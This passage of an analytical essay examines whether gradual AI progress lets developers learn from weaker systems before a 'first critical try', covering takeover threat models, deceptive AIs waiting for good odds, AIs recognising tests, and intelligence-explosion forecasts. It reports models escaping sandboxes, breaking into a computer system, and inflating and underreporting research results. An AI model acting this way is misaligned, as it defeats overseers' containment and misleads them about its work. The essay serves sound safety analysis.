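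This fits the view of Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, who judged most current language models to be pretty well aligned but remained very worried about future ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, evhub, 2025). The next section covers why good behaviour might not last as abilities grow.

Developers also need to know when a model has become dangerous enough to require stronger precautions, and here too outsiders read the evidence differently from the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on much more private data, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold for automating AI research. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months later,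 which is about as long as the time horizon takes to double.

### The pauses of 2026

Iterating as you go depends on a developer being able to stop and correct a serious problem when it finds one. For years nobody knew whether a leading company would do so while racing its competitors. In 2026 OpenAI stopped twice and Anthropic announced a delay.

Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training on 18 August, after an unreleased model got out of its sandbox, and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives two reasons for slowing down: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the highest level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety rules. OpenAI promised better security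 for its research environments and closer monitoring of models' written reasoning.

About a month later, another research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The details may have differed from the first incident, but a model had again reached outside the environment meant to contain it, within weeks of the first response. The second response went further. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

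OpenAI's general approach changed as well. In 2025 it had emphasised learning from systems after release. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the second pause, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI says it can't yet make one that rigorous. Incidents during training have convinced the company that developers need to make some of the argument before the next system exists. That is closer to what MIRI asked for in 2014, although MIRI wanted a theory and OpenAI is asking for documented evidence.

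These pauses count in favour of the premise because a leading company noticed a failure, stopped its most valuable work and changed its methods before any known catastrophe. But nothing in the public accounts suggests that the models resisted the halt, so the pauses don't test whether people could stop a system that could resist and had a reason to. They were also short. Eleven days is about a tenth of the current doubling time, and OpenAI still regarded its pause as a sacrifice. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, and it wants several developers to adopt the same rules.

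Anthropic's delay differs because no incident prompted it. Chief executive Dario Amodei, also the first author of the 2016 agenda, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November) that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, and use the time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

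The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, modelled the training delay in December. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, it estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6% of its six-week length. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and OpenAI's pause has ended. The delay still gives Anthropic's safety researchers six more weeks before training begins.

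Stopping a job also requires someone to notice a reason to stop it. OpenAI can now stop a job in 35 seconds, but Anthropic took seven months to discover that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into a real computer system.

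## Does gradual progress remove the need to be right the first time?

Anthropic learned about the break-in seven months late but could still respond because the model was too weak to do anything irreversible with its access. People who accept the no-iteration premise expect such second chances to end at what they call the "first critical try", the first time an AI is able to cause irreversible disaster if it is misaligned.

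In a critical review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Collier argued that if AI progress is continuous, even if it is fast, "we'll have more than one shot at the goal" (quoted in *Contra Collier on IABIED*). In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares say roughly the opposite. Both sides can accept that weaker systems will come first, but they disagree about whether good results with those systems are a reason to trust the first one that could take over.

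### An argument that doesn't depend on speed

Yudkowsky set out his reasons for pessimism in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wasn't asking for proof of safety. He said he would settle for a powerful AI with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thought people could solve alignment if they had a century and unlimited retries. He also accepted that developers can gather a lot of information from weaker systems. Combined with the 2025 book, his argument runs as follows:

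1. If developers keep building more capable AI, some system will eventually be able to kill or permanently disempower everyone if it tries.
2. Before that point, an attempt would fail, and people could shut the system down and study what went wrong. After that point, an attempt would succeed.
3. Developers therefore do all their testing and repairs on systems whose attempts would fail.
4. The safety of the first system past the threshold depends on what it does when an attempt would succeed, and no earlier system has had that option.
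5. If developers have misjudged this, they can't correct the mistake and try again.

None of these steps depends on how fast abilities grow. The increase that crosses the threshold can be tiny and still matter, because it gives the AI a new option.

The discussion under Boaz Barak's *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reproduces a supplement to the book that illustrates the fourth step. Some people consider making their co-worker Bob the dictator of their country, so they first make him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out, so the trial is weak evidence of what he would do with an army.

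The argument shows that there will be a first critical try, but not that it will go badly. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) compares it to taking a sip from a new bottle of water. If the water is poisoned, the drinker won't get to learn from the mistake, but poison is so unlikely that nobody worries. People also landed on the Moon on the first attempt, after learning enough from tests with less at stake. To reach a pessimistic conclusion, Yudkowsky and Soares need the further premise that tests of weaker AI are a poor guide to what stronger AI will do.

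### Why alignment might fall behind

Soares (2022) defended this premise in an essay on what he called the "sharp left turn". He imagined a company, OpenMind, that trains an AI in games and simulations. The AI learns to pursue goals described in English, to let certain characters remove it from a game, and to answer moral questions well. Its developers conclude that alignment is easy. Then the AI becomes able to work well far outside its training, in fields such as physics and bioengineering, but its willingness to be shut down does not carry over to these new conditions.

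Soares expects this because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls an AI's goals towards the ones its developers want. He also argues that a capable AI has reasons to work around restrictions. His main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on their genes, but when humans became clever enough to understand this, they didn't make passing on their genes their goal, and they invented condoms, which let them have sex without reproducing.

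Soares assumes that the AI's abilities leap forward, though not that it improves itself. The fairly smooth progress since 2020 counts against the assumption of a leap. The mechanism could still operate slowly, with good behaviour becoming a little less reliable each time abilities grow. Developers would be more likely to notice a slow decline than a sudden one, unless the AI was also getting better at hiding it.

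In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), his reply to *AGI Ruin*, Christiano says animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution, because developers can deliberately shape training. He expects that humans carefully bred to be friendly and to accept correction would stay that way across the present range of human ability, though perhaps not far beyond it. He also thinks alignment doesn't have to transfer from weak systems to strong ones in one big step, since developers can keep training an AI as its abilities grow.

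Continued training works well for mistakes that people can see and survive. Suppose a method guarantees that an AI will make at most 20 serious mistakes during its development, because it learns from each one. That would be excellent for most products. But the mistakes could happen at any time, and if one of them is a successful takeover, nobody will be able to correct the AI afterward.

Contrary to Soares, some people claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic. Kutasov and colleagues found examples of both good and bad transfer in their experiments, but only in models too weak to take over.

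### Can people learn enough from weaker systems?

Christiano agrees that people must get alignment right on the first critical try. He disputes the claim that they can't learn about it from experiments and failures beforehand, and he accuses Yudkowsky of treating the two claims as one. The accusation is slightly unfair, since *AGI Ruin* says explicitly that weaker systems provide information. They actually disagree about how useful that information is.

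Yudkowsky offered a rough argument that many of the problems of superintelligence will appear only after AIs have begun to deceive people. One of those problems is an AI that deliberately looks more aligned than it is. If that problem is about average in how early it appears, roughly half of the others will appear after it. Christiano replied that researchers can study deception in advance and, if they solve it, can study the later problems too. If they fail, he argued, the later problems hardly matter because people will already have lost. His reply depends on researchers being able to tell whether they have solved deception, but an AI that is good at deception would make it look as if they had.

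Christiano worries more about institutions. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing forces them to solve it before it is too late.

Barak responds to the Bob story with a version that has many Bobs. The first works as an intern, later ones manage teams, and others become mayor of a town and then governor of a province. Each must hide its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at its other work. Barak finds this very unlikely and expects people to see larger and larger failures. If it still ended in disaster, he says, people would have had many chances to prevent it and failed every time.

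How much it helps to have several misaligned systems to catch, rather than one, depends on how likely each is to give itself away. If each of ten systems has an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is 65%. If each has a 1% chance, it is only about 10%. The chances also may not be independent, because systems trained in similar ways could share whatever makes them good at hiding.

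The book compares AI development to climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings a bigger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. Barak objects that experience with AI so far doesn't support this comparison. But someone on a lower rung would have had the same experience. A reply under the review accepts that progress may be continuous but says this "does not change the need to generalize across" the conditions before and after the threshold.

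Another commenter argues that developers could fix every failure they see and still miss one in the last system. Their monitoring might have improved with each earlier failure, but its decisive test would come only when an AI could take over. Because developers fix the failures they notice, the remaining ones are also increasingly the kind they don't notice, as in Google's run where a penalty made the model mention fewer of its hacks.

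As Barak reads it, the book's main story describes an alignment method that works one day and fails completely after a 16-hour training run on 200,000 chips. He doesn't believe this could happen. Others in the discussion point out that techniques often work at a small scale and fail at a larger one. He accepts this, but thinks people would see the method getting worse. He is probably right about most faults, but if an AI is waiting for a good opportunity, whether people would notice a decline depends on how patient the AI is.

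### Twenty-five small steps

Suppose system 0 has an ability of 1, each later system is 10% more capable than the last, and any system with an ability of 10 or more could take over. System 24 has an ability of 9.8 and system 25 has 10.8. On a graph of ability, the step between them looks like all the others.

Suppose that the first 25 systems, 0 to 24, all behave well. A standard rule for repeated trials gives system 25 a 26/27 chance, or about 96%, of behaving well too, but it assumes that system 25 resembles the earlier ones. As with Bostrom's sandbox, the good results don't show whether the systems are safe or only waiting to misbehave. Dividing the same progress into a hundred smaller steps would only add more results of this kind.

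Evidence about an ordinary fault is much better. If system 0 misreads 1% of its instructions and each later system misreads 5% fewer than the one before, system 24 misreads 0.29%, and system 25 should misread about 0.28%. Crossing the threshold gives the AI no reason to misread more instructions, although each mistake may do more damage afterward.

A sharp threshold is artificial, because an attempt could succeed or fail by luck. Suppose instead that an AI's odds of taking over triple with each system, so that its chance of success is 10% for system 21, 25% for system 22, 50% for system 23, 75% for system 24 and 90% for system 25. All the systems share the same misaligned goals. They value a successful takeover at 100, a failed one at 0, and continuing to behave well at B. An AI with a chance of success p will then make an attempt when

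100p > B

A failed attempt gives people a warning, and how likely they are to get one depends on B:

| Value of behaving well (B) | First system to try | Chance of a warning | Chance of a warning if the steps were tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21 | 90% | 95% |
| 40 | 23 | 50% | 60% |
| 80 | 25 | 10% | 20% |

With tiny steps, the AI tries as soon as its chance of success passes B%, so its chance of failure is 100% minus B%. Smaller steps therefore help a little, but the AI's willingness to wait for better odds matters far more.

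An AI could attempt a takeover early for several reasons. If it expects developers to replace it with a system that has different goals, it gains little by waiting. One of Barak's critics accepts that such an AI might try even with a 10% chance of success, which would give people a warning. But if it expects later systems to share its goals, it can leave the attempt to them. Barak doubts that a model would care only about takeover, identify with its successors and wait for them to act. An AI could also overestimate its chances and try too early, which would be good for people.

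Step size matters much more if developers skip systems. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, time horizons grow by 10% in about two weeks. If ability in this example grew at the same rate, a company that released a model every three months would advance about six systems with each release. If it went straight from system 19 to system 25, the AI's chance of success would jump from about 1% to 90%, so even the most impatient AI in the table would give a warning only 10% of the time.

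### More than one AI

Yudkowsky often describes disasters in which one AI quickly overpowers everybody. Christiano thinks this would happen if somebody magically received an extremely powerful AI, but not in practice. He expects, as he did in his 2018 essay, that slightly weaker AIs will transform the world first, whether by greatly advancing human research or by killing people in less exotic ways.

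Carlsmith separates several ways for AI to gain the power to take over. One system might be able to take over alone, or several might be able to by cooperating. Several might also disempower people without cooperating, if each seized power for its own reasons. Timing matters a lot in that last case, because people may have dealt with one escaped AI before a second escapes six months later, but they may not manage if the escapes are days apart.

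Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to prevent any one AI from becoming strong enough to take over alone, and should try to. This would remove one kind of first critical try. But people might need other powerful AIs to prevent this, for example to defend computers against a superhuman AI hacker. The defending AIs and the hacker could together be strong enough to take over.

Yudkowsky expects superintelligent AIs to cooperate with each other and leave humans out. Christiano answers that developers don't have to rely on the AIs' incentives, because training can select for AIs that find convincing objections to each other's proposals. He also doubts that early systems will understand each other's code well enough to make the reliable deals Yudkowsky has in mind.

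Having more AIs is safer to the extent that they fail independently. If a takeover needs three AIs, and each has an independent 10% chance of being willing to take part, the chance that all three are willing is 0.1%. If the three are copies of one model, the chance could be close to 10%. Models from different companies fall somewhere in between, because the companies train them with similar methods and on much of the same text.

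Even Barak accepts that once AI is built into much of the world's infrastructure, the models could cause an extinction-level disaster if they all suddenly acted maliciously, though he doesn't expect them to behave like a single agent. Having several AIs may replace one decisive moment with a long period in which people gradually become unable to manage without them, possibly without noticing when this becomes irreversible.

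### When does evidence carry over?

A commenter under Barak's review points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions matter only if they affect how the machine works, so Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that crossing the threshold does.

*Lessons On How To Get Things Right On The First Try* describes a workshop exercise that shows when such an inference works. A metal ball will roll down a toy ramp and off the edge, and participants must place a cup on the floor where it will land. They can measure anything and try parts of the run, such as stopping the ball at the bottom of the ramp, but they get only one complete run. If the ball leaves the edge horizontally at speed v and height h, it lands at a distance of

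v × √(2h/g)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. At 2 metres per second from a height of 0.9 metres, that is about 86 centimetres. Most participants fail, but a few succeed by skill.

Partial runs with the ball are good evidence about the full run because the same well-tested law applies to both, and the ball's behavior doesn't depend on which kind of run it is in. Researchers have no comparable law for how an AI's goals change as it becomes more capable, and an AI may well be able to tell when it is being tested, so it could behave differently when it isn't.

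Developers can try to get around the second problem by staging opportunities that look real. Suppose a misaligned AI falls for 10% of these. Fifty independent tests would then catch it 99.5% of the time. If a more capable successor falls for only 0.1%, the same number of tests would catch it about 5% of the time. Both might get a perfect score, but the successor's would be much weaker evidence that it is aligned. As AIs get better at recognizing the tests, the evidence can gradually weaken while the scores stay the same.

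According to the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, researchers with a good enough theory of cognition could read an AI's mind to check what state it enters when it believes it can take over, and try to produce that state in the laboratory. But the theory would still need to hold as the AI becomes more capable, and researchers couldn't test that safely.

Inferences from weaker AIs to stronger ones are most reliable for behaviour that doesn't depend on whether a takeover would succeed. If an AI asks permission out of habit, even when it could get away with not asking, weaker systems will show the habit too, and researchers can measure how it changes as abilities grow. The inference is weakest when developers have trained the AI on the tests, or when the AI would have a reason to behave well whatever its goals.

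### What could observation refute?

Soares's story of a sudden leap could be refuted before AI reaches the threshold. He wrote that he might change his mind if AI passed certain levels of ability without a sharp left turn, though he could say only that he would hopefully recognise those levels when he saw them. He also said in advance that some evidence, such as AIs getting better at moral questions, would not count against his view. He admitted that people who doubt him will probably keep doubting until it is too late, and called this inconvenient.

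People can also test whether alignment falls behind as abilities grow. Good behaviour that kept carrying over to situations unlike those in training, through many generations of models and a large rise in ability, would count against Soares, while a steady decline in how well it carried over would support him. Such tests are most informative while models are still too weak to recognise that they are being tested.

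If an AI made a serious but failed attempt to gain power, that would refute the idea that misaligned AIs always wait until they can win, and would support Barak's expectation of warnings. It wouldn't show that a fix made afterwards would work on a stronger system. If no AI ever made such an attempt, the AIs could be well aligned, or they could be misaligned and waiting until they can win.

How much people can learn from gradual progress depends on its speed. A commenter on *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, thinks its conclusion relies heavily on a very fast takeoff. The commenter says that three years of working with nearly human-level AI would make it far more complicated to judge whether an AI takeover is likely. The five-step argument would still hold, but researchers could use that time to look for better evidence about the AIs' goals.

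Distinguishing aligned AIs from misaligned ones that are waiting to act takes evidence besides behaviour, such as a reliable way to read an AI's goals from its internal workings. Soares says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind. Yudkowsky is less hopeful about inspection. He argued in 2022 that discovering that a medium-strength AI was planning to kill people would not tell developers how to build a stronger one that would not plan this.

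## Could AI that does AI research end the gradual pattern?

Researchers could learn a lot from three years of work with nearly human-level AI, but that period may be shorter. Until recently, people did almost all AI research, and companies produced the fairly smooth trends since 2020 by hiring more researchers and buying more chips. If AI systems take over the research, each improvement would also make them better at research, so they could find the next improvement sooner. Progress could then speed up sharply, even if it was smooth while people did the work.

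### Feedback against diminishing returns

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, asked whether AI that does AI research could end the gradual pattern without new hardware. In a software intelligence explosion, AI progress accelerates because AI systems keep improving AI software, which includes network designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Eth and Davidson expect progress to speed up soon after AI can do the whole research process, because companies could run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends on how quickly researchers use up the easy discoveries.

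Their model describes this with one number, r. It is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research input (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 1.2, doubling software quality takes 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78, times as much cumulative research, so each doubling needs 1.78 times the work of the last. But if research input grows in step with software quality, the work also goes twice as fast, and the doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling needs 2.69 times the work and takes 1.35 times as long. In general:

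time for a doubling / time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling of software takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. Yudkowsky's pile of uranium had a similar threshold, but crossing this one has a milder effect. At an r of 1.2, software has to improve 64-fold before the doubling time halves.

While people do the research, the two cases can look identical. Suppose cumulative research input doubles every 12 months and r is 1.2. Software quality then doubles every 10 months. It also doubles every 10 months if cumulative input doubles every seven months and r is 0.7. Both cases produce the same straight line on a logarithmic graph, but once AI takes over the research, the line bends upward if r is 1.2 and downward if it is 0.7. Telling the cases apart beforehand requires measuring research input as well as progress.

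Eth and Davidson tried to estimate r by comparing software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of human researchers. They concluded that r is probably above 1. The estimate depends heavily on how one counts research input. Training efficiency has been tripling each year, which is about 1.6 doublings. If cumulative research input doubled once a year, r is 1.6, but if it doubled twice a year, r is 0.8. A count of researchers also leaves out the growth in computing power for experiments. If that extra computing power produced much of the progress, adding researchers alone would produce less progress than the estimate implies. r could also fall later, as good ideas become harder to find.

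### Limits from chips and training time

A thousand automated researchers are much less useful if they have to share the same chips. Eth and Davidson treat this as one of two major obstacles. They reply that better algorithms have historically reduced the compute that experiments need, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them as software improves.

The obstacle can change the outcome without stopping research. In the example with an r of 1.2, each doubling needs 1.78 times as much work as the last. If a shortage of chips means that doubling software quality raises research input by only 60%, each doubling takes about 1.11 times as long as the last (1.78 / 1.6). Progress then slows, even though r is above 1.

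The other obstacle is that training a new model can take months. Eth and Davidson expect developers to use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. A fourfold gain in efficiency could halve the length of a training run, leaving only a twofold gain for improving the model. Eth and Davidson accept that the two obstacles would slow progress, but conclude that a software intelligence explosion may still be possible.

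Some sceptics think that AI can become generally capable only through long experience in the real world, which more computing can't speed up. Christiano disagrees, and thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could develop abilities that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

### How good is AI at research?

Research judgement could partly make up for a shortage of chips, because a researcher who chooses better experiments can run fewer. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill separately from programming. In each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data or training a small language model, the tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a second AI writes and runs the code. The tested model gets 40 hours of computing on one advanced chip and up to 120 hours of real time for each task.

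Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, gave them the same coding assistant and the same budgets, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing to reach comparable results, and a run cost about a thirtieth as much. The best models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

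If that rate continued for a year, the best model would be about 37 times as efficient as the experts. This estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 1.7 to 5 months, which would make the model about 300 times as efficient at the short end and about 12 times at the long end.

A second measure from the same experiment, the quality of a model's final result compared with the expert's, shows no acceleration: it doubled every 14.6 months throughout the period. Both findings can be right. Suppose each doubling of computing adds 0.1 to a score, and the expert ends at 1 after 40 hours. A model that is eight times as efficient reaches 1 after five hours, but after 40 hours it scores only 1.3. As with emergent abilities, whether progress looks abrupt depends on the metric. Efficiency is closer to the quantity that matters in the explosion model, because it measures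 how much research a company gets from its chips. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks with quick feedback and easily checked results, and they gave the models the problem to solve.

Epoch AI gave models the less routine task of developing a new training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. Epoch compared their results with a human-designed method from a recent paper that neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading and 15% after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by reusing older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

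Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Picking the best score can make a useless method look good. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will beat the average by about 1.5 points. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

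Newer models didn't fully solve the task either, although they had probably seen the paper in training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the human method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it and gave up after several bad results. So coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty. But this evidence concerns only one method, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year earlier would have.

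Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research in which even the goal was left open. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and access to the open web. It did all the engineering without help, but the researchers behind the original papers reviewed the two papers it wrote and judged both to be clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

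The agents proposed directions much like the human authors' own, then gave up on their most ambitious goals within ten hours, after testing ideas on small or artificial datasets. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance and found many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, which could have biased them, and two papers are a small sample. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures.

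Two other tests found weaknesses in models' judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models were asked to pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the researchers agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares over 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers that human researchers later wrote. The models were fairly good at finding the directions a field was working on, but much worse at turning them into the concrete approaches that people pursued. Agreement with human choices is an imperfect standard, since a better researcher might choose differently.

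Together, these results suggest that AI is already better than experts at improving a metric it is given, but considerably worse at deciding what to work on or when to start over. How much this matters depends on how much of AI research consists of improving metrics.

Anthropic's experience suggests that the share is useful. After 11 weeks of work and interviews with roughly 15 employees, METR estimated that abilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. On those figures, AI assistance alone would give 1.8 times the old pace. The estimate of the overall pace falls to 1.4 times the old one when other companies' models are included. METR found no obvious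 bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

### Forecasts in late 2026

This evidence has changed some people's minds considerably. Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI as good as the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

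AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics without showing much ability to ask deep new questions, an ability many people had thought it would need. Patel argues that this limitation matters less in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want understanding, and a proof is often valuable mainly for the ideas it leads to. AI companies mostly want a recipe that trains a better model, whether or not anyone understands why it works. An AI with patience and wide knowledge of neighbouring fields might find many such recipes.

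Critics replied that someone has to define the number before an AI can improve it. Patel answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI research already has good measures, such as loss on text the model hasn't seen, or how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. He is right that a company can check these cheaply. But loss hardly reflects many individual skills, and Epoch AI's models gamed their measure when they got stuck. Patel's reply is strongest for improvements that help with almost everything, such as the transformer, which researchers originally designed for translation.

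Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself, is more alarmed. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year closer to 10% than 1%, and well above 10% if developers proceed at full speed without precautions that would slow them significantly. In an older interview with Patel, *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, he gave timelines of 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040.

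This mechanism seems to fit Christiano's 2018 case for continuity. He always expected AI to speed up AI research, and weaker systems did come first, with a great deal of money behind them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, finds the picture remarkably close to the one Christiano might have given in 2016, except for the timing.

Economic growth is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. World output has been growing by about 3% a year, and it would need to grow by about 19% a year to double in four years. If superintelligence arrived by the end of 2027 and output then doubled within a year, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's own definition, because no four-year doubling would have come first. It would also be far from the borderline cases, where he had put most of his probability of a fast takeoff. And it would count against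 his claim that a slightly worse AI has almost as large an effect, at least on output. Christiano never ruled out such a takeoff, and he now says there is very little chance of a transition that "looks smooth". But Yudkowsky's expectation that output would stay near its usual trend until very late would have been more accurate on this point.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that the feedback loop will go so far. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he and Kokotajlo discussed a loop that runs on a fixed pool of chips, continues through many orders of magnitude and compresses about ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gave this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Kokotajlo also thought full automation of AI research slightly more likely than not in 2027, while Erdil's median date is 2040.

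Erdil's position doesn't require r to be below 1 today. A feedback loop could accelerate through a few doublings and then run out of discoveries. He cares less about whether progress speeds up at first than about whether software improves tenfold or a millionfold, and there is little evidence so far on how large the improvement would be.

Ramez Naam is also sceptical, as the title of a September 2026 essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, shows. Naam's comparison of benchmarks with data from inside OpenAI and Google gives one reason for doubt. If AI's usefulness at real work is growing much more slowly than its benchmark scores, research input may also be growing more slowly than those scores suggest, which would weaken the feedback just as a shortage of chips would.

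The number of people who have shortened their forecasts is weak evidence by itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes many of the November revisions as reactions to METR's report, so counting them separately partly counts the same evidence more than once.

### Has takeoff started?

People who expect an explosion can object that nothing observed so far tests their view, because takeoff hasn't begun. The objection has a good deal of support. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, states that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. In July, OpenAI judged that none of its GPT-5.6 models reached the "High" threshold for self-improvement in its safety rules (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). And in June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic stressed that AI could not yet design its own successor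 without human help.

If progress follows the same curve whether r is 1.2 or 0.7 while people do the research, observing that curve shouldn't make either value seem more likely. So the smooth progress since 2020 is almost no evidence about what happens after automation. Faster research with AI assistance wouldn't show that an explosion is coming either, because AI could double the pace of research and still leave r below 1.

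Partial automation can look undramatic until very late. Suppose that AI does its share of the research instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Going from 90% to 99% therefore speeds up research tenfold, as much as going from zero to 90%. The real effect would be smaller, because AI takes time and experiments need chips, but a steady rise in AI's share could still end in a steep acceleration.

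AI's share of AI research has been rising quickly. Anthropic reported that Claude led over 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, according to Patel's essay on mathematics. The figure is imprecise because it depends on the company's own definition of "led". Still, researchers would need records like this to estimate r before automation is complete, along with the number of people, the amount of chip time and the resulting progress. METR saw some of that information at Anthropic, but much of it is still secret.

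### How much time would developers have to fix problems?

The *Technical primer* raises the possibility that progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do and to test safeguards. The explosion model gives a rough idea of when. Suppose that automation makes research about four times as fast at first, so that the first doubling of software quality takes eight weeks instead of about 33. Count each eightfold gain, or three doublings, as one generation of AI, with the number of chips fixed:

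| Generation after automation | r = 0.7 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 33 weeks | 24 weeks | 21 weeks |
| Second | 81 weeks | 24 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Third | 198 weeks | 24 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Fourth | 482 weeks | 24 weeks | 8 weeks |
| Fifth | 1,175 weeks | 24 weeks | 5 weeks |

At the recent human pace, an eightfold gain takes about 99 weeks. Suppose developers need 12 weeks to test a model, fix the problems they find and release it, which is about how long Anthropic took to reduce Claude's shortcuts in coding in 2025. If r is 0.7, they can complete two cycles in the first generation, six in the second and 16 in the third. If r is 1.2, they can complete one in each of the first two generations, but from the third onward, a new generation arrives before they finish fixing the old one. They could pause to catch up, but by the fourth generation each pause would have to last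 more than four weeks, whereas OpenAI's second pause of 2026 lasted 11 days.

The size of the first speed-up matters as much as r. If automation made research 20 times as fast instead of four times, every figure in the table would be a fifth as large. Even with an r of 0.7, the first generation would then take less than seven weeks, which is too short for a single cycle, though the second would take 16 weeks. Developers could miss the failures that mattered in the initial burst even if they had plenty of time later.

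AI could speed up the safety work too. If it did nine of the 12 weeks of work ten times as fast and people did the other three at their usual speed, a cycle would take about four weeks. With an r of 1.2, that would fit into each of the first five generations. But the AI would be reporting on the safety of systems like itself, and the models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their results on a task with much less at stake. If people spent two more weeks checking the AI's work, a cycle would take about six weeks and would no longer fit into the fifth generation.
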